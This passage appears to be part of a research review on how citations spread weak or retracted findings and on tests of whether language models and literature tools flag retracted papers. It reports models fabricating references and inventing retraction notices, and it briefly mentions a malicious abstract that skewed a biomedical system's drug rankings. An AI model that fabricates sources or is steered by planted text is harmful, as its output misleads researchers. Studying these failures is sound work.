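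These objections don't undermine the narrower claim that a human reference list is a poor answer key for topical relevance. But the 51% is not a good estimate of the share of human citations that are justified, particularly outside computer science, and the analysis covered only references available on the preprint server arXiv. Sahu and colleagues suggest showing future judges the passage around each citation. A judge could then recognise that PyTorch is cited to credit software, but it would need a separate instruction and the retraction record to mark down a withdrawn trial that fits the passage.

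## Theoretical models of how weak evidence spreads

Human authors spread weak papers by citing them long before language models existed. An AI research assistant is exposed to the same problem because it searches their papers and follows their citations. Older theories describe how citations between people build up belief in a claim. Researchers are now studying whether AI systems make the distortion worse.

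### Citations attract citations

Papers that already have many citations tend to get more. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price called this cumulative advantage and modelled it with a simple rule in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976).

chance of receiving the next citation ∝ existing citations + 1

The "+ 1" comes from counting publication itself as a first citation. Without it, a new paper could never get started.

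Suppose a retracted paper has 99 citations and a sound paper that contradicts it has 9. Their weights, each one more than the citation count, are 100 and 10, so the next citation to either paper is ten times as likely to go to the retracted one. If they share another 110 citations, the retracted paper gets 100 of them on average and the sound one gets 10. The average lead grows from 90 citations to 180, regardless of which paper is right.

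The rule also gives early papers a large advantage. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, replaced the 1 with an adjustable constant r and calculated a paper's expected number of citations from its place in the order of publication.

average citations = r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

Here t runs from 0 for the first paper in a field to 1 for the latest, and α is 2 plus r divided by the average number of references per paper. For 2,407 papers on the theory of networks, the best fit was r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With those values, a paper published 5% of the way through the sequence should have about 60 citations, and one published halfway through should have fewer than 5. An original finding therefore has a large citation advantage over a later refutation. The actual counts were similarly uneven, as the first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations and the second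 tenth averaged 26.

Newman also found exceptions to the rule. Some later papers on networks received far more citations than it predicts, and papers on adult neural stem cells showed no first-mover effect, perhaps because they joined an established field. The rule's results also depend on the constant r. Raising r from 1 to 6.38 reduces the weight of the retracted paper with 99 citations from ten times that of its rival to about seven times.

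Authors also respond to retractions, which Price's rule leaves out. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) starts from an earlier network model in which people hear a false finding from their contacts and may later hear that a journal has retracted it. The model assumes that news of a retraction interests only people who already know the finding. Some of them never hear the news and keep the false belief. But the news spreads more easily when more people know the finding, so the model predicts that famous results are easier to retract than obscure ones.

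To test this, Memon and colleagues matched 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with unretracted papers from the same journal, field and year that had the same number of citations by the time of the retraction. The more citations a retracted paper had, the more it lost over the next five years. The proportional loss also tended to be larger for highly cited papers, though the difference between papers with 9 to 30 citations and those with more than 30 was not statistically significant.

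The retracted paper in the example should therefore gain fewer citations than Price's rule predicts. Mohasel Arjomandi found that retracted papers drop, on average, to 0.47 times the citations of comparable papers. That drop would cut the paper's weight from 100 to 47, which is still almost five times the weight of the sound paper. Price's rule may describe a tool that ranks papers by total citations better than it describes human authors.

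### How a claim gained authority without new data

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) follows one medical claim through the literature. The claim is that muscle fibres in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to discuss it.

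Ten of the papers at the centre of the analysis had data on whether the claim was true. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Three of the neglected six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive four, so citing authors seem to have avoided papers because of their results rather than because of who wrote them.

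Review articles did much to spread the belief. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. Paths can multiply much faster than citations. If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four data papers, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553, while critical paths reached only 28. The path counts exaggerate the growth of belief, since nobody reads every chain, but the citation counts are also lopsided, at 636 supportive to 21 critical.

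Greenberg calls this growth amplification, which means adding citations to papers that have no data on the claim. Amplification is different from a tool citing weak sources above a baseline rate.

Some citations also changed what the cited paper had reported:

- Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients. Within ten years, 7,848 supportive paths ran through those three citations.
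- Papers stated as fact that the protein builds up before other damage appears, and cited papers that had only suggested it. Of 37 citations for this point, nine led to papers that did not mention the timing at all.
- Seven papers cited conference abstracts as if they were full articles, which let claims into the literature without published methods or data.

Greenberg then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities by the same network measure. This partly follows from the simulation's design, because the measure depends on incoming citations and the simulation added them. But the result shows that the neglected papers could reach equal standing with more citations and no new experiments.

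A colleague checked the text and citations for 17% of the papers, but one claim isn't enough to tell how common the pattern is. Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 studies of lung surgery that cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned the operation's benefit received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traced two popular claims, one about food and one about water, to documents that gave no source or did not contain the claim. Researchers chose all of these cases, so how often the pattern occurs remains unknown.

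An assistant that started with one of Greenberg's four reviews and followed its references would mostly find the supporting data. Its answer could then omit most of the evidence against the claim even if every sentence matched its source.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes's rule gives the size of the error when a repeated claim passes for new evidence. It works most simply with odds.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

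The likelihood ratio is the probability of a study's result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and each independent study has a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No studies | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |
| One study | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Two independent studies | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
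| One study and a paper that repeats it | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| The same two papers after the study's retraction | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |

A paper that only repeats a study has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would report the same thing whether or not the hypothesis was true. Treating it as independent evidence puts the probability of the hypothesis at 0.8 instead of 0.5. If four reviews repeat one study, the same mistake puts it at 0.996. Greenberg's network probably contains a real case of such repetition, since two of the four supportive papers seem to report mostly the same data without citing each other.

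If a tool removes the retracted study but still counts the paper that repeats it as evidence, it arrives at 0.5 when the right answer is 0.2. The tool therefore has to know which papers depended on retracted studies, as well as filter out the studies themselves.

Since a retraction doesn't prove a finding false, the probability returns to 0.2 rather than zero. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* follows a 2012 *Nature* paper about cell death that the journal retracted in 2014 after several groups failed to reproduce the result. Two later papers by other researchers suggested that the result might hold after all. The failed attempts were evidence against the result, but a retraction over an authorship dispute, for example, would not be.

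Leaving out a null result can distort a conclusion as much as double counting. If a third independent study finds no effect and has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, it cancels one of the two positive studies and brings the probability from 0.8 back to 0.5. A reader who never finds that study will still put the probability at 0.8.

### The null result gap and the amplification index

Chauhan's argument about missing null results concerns AI scientist systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results, often with another model as judge. Chauhan first measures how much the literature overstates the support for its hypotheses.

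null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan estimates the share of hypotheses that are true from a well-known project that repeated 100 studies and replicated about 36% of them. If papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, a figure for which Chauhan gives no source, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan also bases the estimates for drug discovery (0.60) and cancer biology (0.35) on replication projects, but doesn't show the subtraction. A failed replication doesn't prove a hypothesis false, so more than 36% of the psychology hypotheses may be true.

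The amplification index then multiplies three numbers, one for each stage at which an AI system might favour positive findings.

amplification index = retrieval × generation × evaluation = 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan bases the 1.4 for retrieval on evidence that strong results from social science experiments were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, and that authors tend to leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts, where searches look for them. The 1.3 for generation comes from a 2025 study in which language models' summaries of research were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to broaden the claims. The 1.2 for evaluation comes from tests of AI judges, including GPT-4, which had a preference of around 30% for whichever answer came first.

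Chauhan calls these multipliers rounded, conservative estimates based on the published effects, and also tries lower values. Multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 give a combined multiplier of 1.52, and using 1.1 at every stage gives 1.33.

### Problems with the index

Chauhan assumes amplification by defining every multiplier as at least 1, so the lower values can't test whether it happens. The index can be small, but it can never show that a system corrects the literature.

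The evidence for the multipliers also comes from other settings, and some of it does not clearly favour positive findings. Publication bias acts before anyone searches and is already part of the null result gap, so using it again for retrieval counts it twice. Of the evidence for retrieval, only the point about titles and abstracts concerns searching. A summary can broaden a null result as easily as a positive one, and a judge biased toward the first answer favours positive findings only if they usually come first. A research assistant that only answers a question may have no judging stage, which would leave a combined multiplier of 1.4 × 1.3 = 1.82.

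Chauhan later uses the same symbol for a different quantity, the gap multiplied by the index. For psychology this is 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22. The gap is a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1, even for a system that presented every hypothesis as successful when all of them were false. That maximum is only 1.79 times the original 0.56. Chauhan says that 1.22 is not a probability but a sign of a saturated system, with little pressure left to represent failed hypotheses. It is hard to see what anyone could measure to check this interpretation.

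Multiplying odds would avoid this. If 92 in 100 hypotheses look successful, the odds are 11.5 to 1, and multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96 in 100. The change is small because the literature was already so one-sided. On this reading, the gap the system inherits from the literature is a bigger problem in psychology than anything the system adds.

Chauhan acknowledges that the multipliers are first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system, and that the three fields have unusually well-documented replication problems. The model treats the stages as independent, but Chauhan expects their biases to reinforce one another, which could make the true effect larger. Chauhan still regards as robust the qualitative claim that systems without access to null results, retractions and the origins of each claim are more likely to amplify the bias than to correct it.

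That may be right, but an assistant with such access could have a multiplier below 1, because it can read more papers than a person has time for and check the status of each one. In Greenberg's network, four data papers supported the claim and six weighed against it, yet citations to them ran about 16 to 1 in its favour, so citing authors had shifted the odds roughly 23-fold. An assistant that found all ten papers and weighted them equally would add no bias and would undo nearly all of that shift. If it also dropped retracted positive studies, it could do better than the published record, though it still couldn't retrieve results that nobody wrote up. No one seems to have measured a multiplier below 1 in a working assistant, but Chauhan's values above 1 aren't measurements either.

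Chauhan proposes the right kind of test, which starts with a collection of papers whose null results are all known. Testers could record the ratio of positive to null findings in the collection, in the search results, in the passages the writing model receives and in the answer. Dividing each ratio by the one before it would give a measured multiplier for each stage, which could be above or below 1. Testers would also need to try the same questions with ordinary search and human reviewers for comparison. For the judging stage, they could give the judge positive and null write-ups with equally strong support and see which it favors. The retraction-aware score would not be enough, because it doesn't detect missing null results.

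### When AI-written papers re-enter the literature

The index covers a single pass from literature to answer. Chauhan also worries about answers that become preprints, which later systems then find and cite. One system's claim could then seem to confirm itself, which is the double-counting error on a larger scale. Two groups have simulated such loops and got nearly opposite results.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, began with a pool of 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. A model received 30 randomly chosen papers, with invented author names and no citation counts, and wrote a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. It did this 120 times, and the 120 new pieces joined the pool for the next round. After 12 rounds of citing, the real papers made up a twelfth of the pool. The study used eight models from OpenAI and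 Google, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On average, the models came to prefer the real papers. They cited a real paper 33% of the times they saw one in the first round and 63% in the last, while the rate for AI-written papers stayed between 27% and 34%. But the real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, because by the end the models rarely saw them. That final share was about 1.9 times the real papers' share of the pool, so the models were filtering out some of the AI-written work.

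Competition explains part of the rise. A real paper was more likely to be cited when it happened to appear beside fewer other real papers, and in the most sensitive model each additional real paper lowered its chance of a citation by about 3 percentage points. Alemohammad and colleagues don't attribute the whole rise to the scarcity of real papers, because later generations of AI-written papers also received fewer citations than the first. Citing a paper never made it more likely to appear again, so their pool had no cumulative advantage.

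Druck and Smith (2026) found in *RAG Collapse* that models preferred their own text. They work at a marketing firm and used consumer questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. A model answered each question ten times from real web pages. It then expanded one or more answers into articles, which replaced some of the sources or joined a searchable pool, and the process repeated. Druck and Smith called a question collapsed when all ten answers named the same items or, for more general questions, paraphrased one another.

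Of 1,528 simulations with versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest search-based test, with 742 questions, the collapsed share rose from 7% to 74%. In a test with 101 questions, replacing a single original source with a self-written article raised the share from 3% to 23%. The models cited their own articles more often than chance would predict, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality.

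The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Each article in *RAG Collapse* was an expanded answer to a question the model was then asked again, so it matched that question unusually well. In the other experiment, the AI-written papers covered a broad topic, and the model had to choose among 30 titles and abstracts. The second set-up is closer to what happens with scientific questions, but a deep research report posted online and later retrieved for the same question would resemble the first. Neither experiment added new human work after the start, which exaggerates how fast AI text takes over, and neither checked whether the claims that persisted were true.

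*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found evidence outside simulations for separate parts of the loop. AI-written text and invented references have entered published papers, and AI systems train on scholarly papers and retrieve them. In one controlled experiment, a single malicious abstract substantially changed how a biomedical system ranked drugs for diseases. But the review found no case in which anyone had followed a particular AI-written paper into a known collection, shown that it changed a later system, and traced that change into another paper.

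## Tests of whether language models recognise retracted papers

An AI assistant's information about a retraction can come from a database flag, a notice on the publisher's page or the language model's training text. A chatbot that answers without searching has only the training text. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 of how models treat retracted papers mix three questions: whether the model can identify a paper that a journal has retracted, whether it mentions the retraction unprompted, and whether it can find the flaw from the paper's text.

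A model that can identify retracted papers but doesn't mention the retractions in its answers may only need better instructions, while one that can't identify them needs access to a retraction database. A model that could detect flaws in a paper's text would also flag bad papers that no journal has retracted yet.

### Quality reports without a warning

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT mentions retractions without being asked. The researchers combined records from Scopus and from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, into a list of 56,705 papers. They selected the papers with the most attention in news media, Wikipedia and social media, then dropped those without a usable abstract, leaving 217. Journals had retracted 173 of these, and most of the others had corrections, expressions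 of concern or public criticism. A model is most likely to recognise problems with well-known papers like these, because its training data will include many reports of them.

In September 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the title and abstract of each paper and asked it to grade the research. The prompt contained the guidelines of the Research Excellence Framework, a British national exercise that grades research from 1* to 4*. The researchers repeated each request 30 times and searched the resulting 6,510 reports for words such as "retract", "violation" and "error".

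No report mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. A few mentioned errors, but these were unrelated to the journals' concerns. The average grade was between 3* ("internationally excellent") and 4* ("world leading") for 73% of the papers. GPT-4o mini graded 27 papers below 2.5*, mostly on the grounds that the study was weak or unoriginal, and described the topic as controversial for five of them.

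The model's training data ended in October 2023, but that explains little, since only eight of the 217 papers first drew serious concerns after that date. Two further papers were accidentally entered with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and they averaged 1.01* and 1.13*. GPT-4o mini evidently marks a paper down when the input includes a retraction notice, although the missing abstracts may also have lowered these two scores.

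Thelwall told the journalist Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that the team did not ask about retraction directly "because that's not what a user would do". That is a fair reason, but few users ask for grades on a British research scale either, and the guidelines may have led the model to judge only the abstract. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o mini failed to mention the retractions because it had no information about them or because it did not use the information it had.

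The second part of the study is closer to ordinary use. Thelwall and colleagues extracted 61 simple claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity". They excluded papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, because those retractions do not invalidate the finding. They then gave GPT-4o mini each claim ten times and asked, "Is the following statement true?"

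Of the 610 answers, 44% called the claim true or probably true, 10% called it consistent with research and 13% called it partly true. Another 22% said the claim was not established or lacked support, and 1% called it false. The rest described it as uncertain or disputed. Two people sorted the answers into these groups and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.60.

GPT-4o mini's answers about five claims varied by chance. It classified each claim as true in at least one answer and as untrue or unproven in another. Its answers consistently cast doubt on another five claims, three of which were about COVID-19. The researchers suggest that the model had either been trained on a lot of text about COVID-19 or been given special safeguards for the subject.

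A positive answer isn't always a mistake, because other studies may support a retracted claim. But the claim that one fossil species was the earliest known cheetah was certainly false, because the species' only fossil was a forgery. The journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. GPT-4o mini may agree with two thirds of all plausible scientific statements, whether or not the papers behind them were retracted. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved in the study, told Khedkar that language models tell people what they want to hear. Testing matched claims from unretracted papers would have shown whether the retractions affected the model's answers.

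### Asking about the retraction directly

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) followed up on the earlier failure to mention retractions by asking models directly whether articles had been retracted. The test used 161 of the same prominent papers, all retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before any of the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B were tested without web access.

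The prompt told the model that it was an academic researcher concerned about retractions and explained what a retraction is. It then gave a title and abstract and asked for a yes or no on whether the paper had been retracted, the reason for any retraction and the text of the notice. GPT OSS recognised 29 of the 161 retracted papers (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%).

All three models recognised the same 14 retracted papers, when less than one would be expected by chance, and all three missed the same 125. The models had therefore learned about some retractions in training, but in little detail. Gemma's explanation for the retraction of a paper on superconductivity was fabricated data and poor reproducibility. The journal's stated reason was that the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing. Most of the detailed explanations were wrong in a similar way,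 so a model's explanation is unreliable even when the model correctly identifies a paper as retracted.

The 12% to 18% may understate what the models retained. When they answered "no", they often explained that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, probably because the prompt told them to answer "from its title and abstract". The prompt also left out the authors and the journal, which might have helped them connect the paper with its retraction. A model might do better if given the full reference and asked what it remembered.

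Thelwall also checked for false alarms, using 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. Given titles and abstracts, the three models produced 28 false claims of retraction in about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. Given full texts, they produced 55 in about 49,000, 40 from GPT OSS and 15 from Gemma. Nearly 47,000 other full-text answers were missing or in the wrong format, so the low full-text rate covers only about half of the attempts. Some false alarms included elaborate invented retraction notices, one of which listed the earlier articles that the authors had supposedly plagiarised.

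Even if a model wrongly flags only 0.06% of sound papers, most of its flags can be wrong, because retracted papers are so rare. Suppose a model checks 100,000 papers, of which 0.2%, or 200, are retracted. At the three models' average rate of 15%, it would recognise 30 of them and miss 170. It would also wrongly flag about 57 sound papers, so only about a third of its 87 flags would be right. The true share is probably lower, because the 15% comes from famous cases. Thelwall advises ignoring such flags, which seems right for models without web access.

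In 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, which of 132 publications had been retracted, as described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Fifty were the most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions of any author in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were Boldt's most cited unretracted papers, and the remaining 32 were by other authors named J. Boldt.

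On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5% of those by the other authors, which suggests that they judged papers partly by the author's reputation. Among Boldt's papers, they were less than three times as likely to flag a retracted paper as an unretracted one, so a flag was fairly weak evidence that a particular paper had been retracted.

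These chatbots recognised a larger share than Thelwall's three models did, but the two tests aren't comparable, because the references in Metze's list identified the author and some of the chatbots, such as Copilot, can search the web. A list in which 38% of the entries are retracted is also unlike a normal bibliography. The task is realistic, though. Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might well paste a reference list into a chatbot and ask it to check the entries.

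Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots in July, three months after the first round, with the original prompt and a shorter one. The answers had changed, and some chatbots now called a paper "worth double-checking" instead of answering yes or no. Metze considers such answers useless in practice. They could still save some work if the flagged papers reliably included all the retracted ones, but the first-round results give little reason to expect that.

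### Questions written around one retracted paper

Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues instead wrote questions based on retracted papers and checked whether the answers referred to those papers. In their first test, they asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. With 21 questions, the true rate of such references could be anywhere from about 11% to 45%.

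The most quoted numbers on the subject come from a larger test by some of the same researchers, *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025). Yao, Gu and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed between December 2024 and February 2025 and selected 93 retracted research papers on stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" and put it to ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-v3. They recorded whether the answer relied on a retracted paper, whether it mentioned the retraction and whether it contained a fabricated reference.

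| Answers out of 93 | ChatGPT-4o | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a retracted paper | 74 | 69 | 1 |
| Used one and warned of the retraction | 46 or 47 | 32 | 0 |
| Contained a fabricated reference | 5 | 15 | 82 |

The study's text and table disagree on two of these counts. ChatGPT gave 47 warnings according to the text and 46 according to the table. For Grok, the number of answers that used retracted papers is first 53 in the text but later 69, which matches the table. The 53 can't be right, because Grok and ChatGPT used 59 of the same papers, according to the study.

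The study reports that ChatGPT warned the reader in 49.5% of all 93 questions and Grok in 34.4%. A more useful measure counts only the answers that used a retracted paper. In those, ChatGPT warned the reader about 63% of the time and Grok about 46%.

DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once because it rarely found real papers, not because it was cautious. In 82 answers it made up a reference, in eight it described findings without naming a paper, and in two it named an unretracted one. Ranking the three models by how seldom they used retracted papers would therefore put DeepSeek first, although it was the least reliable. Searching for one of its invented titles sometimes led to the retracted paper, so the model may have retained some of the content without the reference.

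The figure of 84 out of 93 counts the papers that at least one of the three models used, but Chauhan quotes it as if it applied to the three models together. ChatGPT used 74 papers and Grok used 69, with 59 in common, for a total of 84 different papers. DeepSeek used only one, which ChatGPT had also used. The three models had no paper in common.

The high rates also depend on the form of the question. Each question asked "Which study concludes that ...?", and the only correct answer was a retracted paper. Yao and colleagues expected a good model to retrieve most of these papers. A model that names the paper has done what the user asked, and its only fault is leaving out the retraction warning. ChatGPT's 80% therefore mostly measures how well it finds a paper from a description.

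A small comparison in the same study supports this reading. The researchers wrote questions in the same way from 20 unretracted papers, matched by journal and year to the first 20 retracted ones. Grok identified 16 (80%) of the unretracted papers, compared with 74% of the retracted ones. ChatGPT identified eight of the first ten and gave relevant links for all of the second ten. DeepSeek made up references in all 20 answers. None of the models called an unretracted paper retracted. ChatGPT and Grok seem to find retracted and unretracted papers about equally well, although 20 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

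These tests can't show how often retracted papers appear in ordinary use. Someone who asks whether a treatment helps patients with a brain tumour is asking a broader question than one that describes a single paper's conclusion, and dozens of unretracted papers may also be relevant. The wording of the question may partly explain why GPT-4o used retracted papers in 80% of the stem-cell answers but only 24% of those on medical imaging, though the subjects and dates also differ. To measure ordinary use, researchers would have to use questions that real users asked.

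The warning rates are also hard to generalise, because the stem-cell sample made warnings unusually easy. The researchers found their papers by searching titles for "retracted" or "retraction", so any model that fetched the PubMed record would have had the word in its input. ChatGPT's links suggest that it was searching the web for at least some answers. If so, many of its warnings came from reading the page rather than from training, which would help to explain why it did so much better than Thelwall's models without web access. Even so, ChatGPT sometimes left out the warning for these clearly labelled papers.

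Grok's answers also became more detailed and focused more on retractions as a session went on, and the pattern started again after each pause. The 93 answers are therefore not independent, and the study's margin of error for each model is too narrow. A user who asks Grok a single question would get an answer like those at the start of a session, which focused least on retractions.

### Finding the flaw in the text

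A model that could detect the flaws in a paper would not need a record of its retraction. Thelwall tested for this ability in a follow-up with the full texts from the eight MDPI journals. Thelwall asked the model whether each article contained any clear errors in the design or application of its methods, and told it not to mention errors it was unsure about.

The models reported "clear errors" in most of the papers. Gemma reported them in 97% to 100% of the articles in every journal. GPT OSS ranged from 58% in *Humanities* to 95% in *Sustainability*, and DeepSeek from 58% to 86%, though it often ignored the required format. The results varied much more by model than by journal, which suggests that each model has its own threshold for reporting an error. In a manual check of 30 articles, some of the reported errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only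 two were plausible, and both were too complex to settle.

Such a verdict is weak evidence of a fatal flaw. Even if Gemma flagged every fatally flawed paper, it also flags at least 97% of the others, so by Bayes's rule its flag multiplies the odds of a fatal flaw by at most 1/0.97, or about 1.03. For GPT OSS, the highest possible multiplier is 1/0.58, or about 1.7, in *Humanities*. These calculations assume that the published papers are sound, though some of them surely aren't. The follow-up also included no set of retracted papers, so it measured only how readily the models object, not how often they find a flaw that matters.

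Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested the opposite case, papers with a known fatal error. They randomly selected 245 of 1,225 suitable papers whose authors had withdrawn them from arXiv and explained the error in a note. They asked five models available in May and June 2025, without web access, to list up to five of the most critical problems in each paper. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then judged whether any listed problem was exactly the one the paper's authors had described, and a match counted only if both agreed.

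OpenAI's o3 found the authors' error in 48% of the papers when it received them as PDFs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini found 38% to 39%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 11%, largely because it reported no problem in 65% of the papers. Its rate rose to 24% when it received the papers' source code instead of the PDFs, so it probably had some trouble reading the files.

For models that had only the text, 48% is impressive. But on average the two judges confirmed only about 30% of the problems that o3 listed for a paper, and o3 nearly always listed five, the maximum. On its own, the Gemini judge would have credited o3 with finding the error in 80% of the papers, while the o3 judge would have credited it with 50%. Because the judges differed so widely in strictness and no human experts checked their verdicts, the ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. The test also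 included no papers without a known error, so it did not measure how many sound papers o3 would wrongly fault.

The result also doesn't apply to most of the retracted papers in the other tests. About four in five of the arXiv papers were in mathematics or physics, where a faulty step in a proof is visible in the manuscript. Zhang and Abernethy excluded errors that a reader could not detect from the manuscript, such as unreliable raw data or a bug in the code. They would therefore have excluded the invented corvanil trial, with its copied patient records. To detect fraud of that kind, a model needs the data or the retraction notice.

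The results of Thelwall's follow-up and the arXiv test are fairly consistent. A capable model can often include the real flaw in a list of complaints, but it produces similar lists for papers that nobody has found reason to withdraw. These lists can help a human reviewer who has time to check five suggestions, but an assistant that used them to decide which papers to exclude would reject much of the literature.

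### What newer models might change

The models named in these tests all date from 2024 or 2025, even in Thelwall's 2026 study. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, a related test of literature tools and chatbots, included ChatGPT 5, which ranked first but handled only 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly. Models from 2026 could perform quite differently, particularly at finding flaws, where Zhang and Abernethy expected further gains from newer models and more elaborate methods.

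Training data cannot include retractions issued after the data ends, so even better models cannot learn of them from training. It would be easy to test whether newer models retain more of the older retractions, because Thelwall published the full prompt. A repeat of the test could use the same 161 papers, with and without web search. Adding a neutral question about each paper's findings would show whether the models also mention the retractions they can identify.

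## Tests of whether literature search tools report retractions

A tool that searches the literature can look up even a retraction issued yesterday, but in tests from 2025, most tools didn't do this reliably. The results depended on how famous the retraction was and on where the word "retracted" appeared in the paper's record. Some tools scored well on a paper because they never found it.

### Nine free tools and 15 retracted papers

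In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (May 2026), Sebastian Labenbacher and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz tested free versions of six general assistants and three research tools (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS) between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list and the five most recently retracted papers as of 23 May 2025. Thirteen of the 15 were medical, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the scare about vaccines and autism.

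For each paper, the researchers asked every tool to do five things:

1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the paper, given its title and authors.
4. Say whether the paper had been retracted.
5. Explain why it had been retracted.

Each question was asked twice, which made 1,350 prompts in all. An overview or list counted as wrong if it included the retracted paper without a warning. Vague wording such as "heavily criticized" also counted as wrong, since a reader couldn't tell from it that the journal had withdrawn the paper. The main score was the number of papers for which a tool got all five answers right.

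| Tool | All five correct (of 15) | Unflagged in overviews (of 15) | Rating changed on repeat (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

The research tools together scored 0 of 45, while the general assistants scored 36 of 90, and the research tools' zeros are too consistent to be chance. But all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the gap. A tool that answered 60% of the questions correctly, with errors spread at random, would get all five right for only about one paper in 13 and would have a 30% chance of scoring zero overall.

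Errors probably weren't random, either. A tool that can't answer one type of question fails on all 15 papers, however well it answers the other questions. Claude and Consensus each included six retracted papers in their overviews without a warning, yet Claude got full marks for seven papers and Consensus for none. The difference must come from the three questions that named the paper. Someone who wanted only an overview would have been about as safe with either tool.

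The scoring also penalises a tool that deliberately leaves out retracted papers and their notices. Its overviews would contain no retracted papers, but it would score zero because it couldn't explain why a journal had retracted a paper. Labenbacher and colleagues report a similar pattern for OpenEvidence, a medical tool restricted to health professionals, which did well in the overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers. They analysed it separately because it covered only some of the papers.

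The overview results are closer to ordinary use, but 15 papers are too few to rank nine tools. Copilot left 2 papers unflagged and SciSpace left 8. Two equally good tools would differ by that much about one time in 20, and nine tools make 36 pairs, so about two pairs would differ that much by chance even if all nine were equally good.

A low count can also mean that the tool didn't find the paper. To check this, the researchers later added a control group of unretracted papers and asked only for the overview and the list. The tools found the paper in "up to 90% of cases", but that figure is a maximum and comes from newer versions of the tools. Copilot's two unflagged papers would suggest that it was filtering if it would normally have found 13 of 15 comparable sound papers, but not if it would have found only three. A smaller problem is that ChatGPT 4 wrote the keywords for papers that had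 none. Other assistants' keywords overlapped with its own by 68% to 74%, so ChatGPT may have had a slight advantage.

### One tool before and after a change of data

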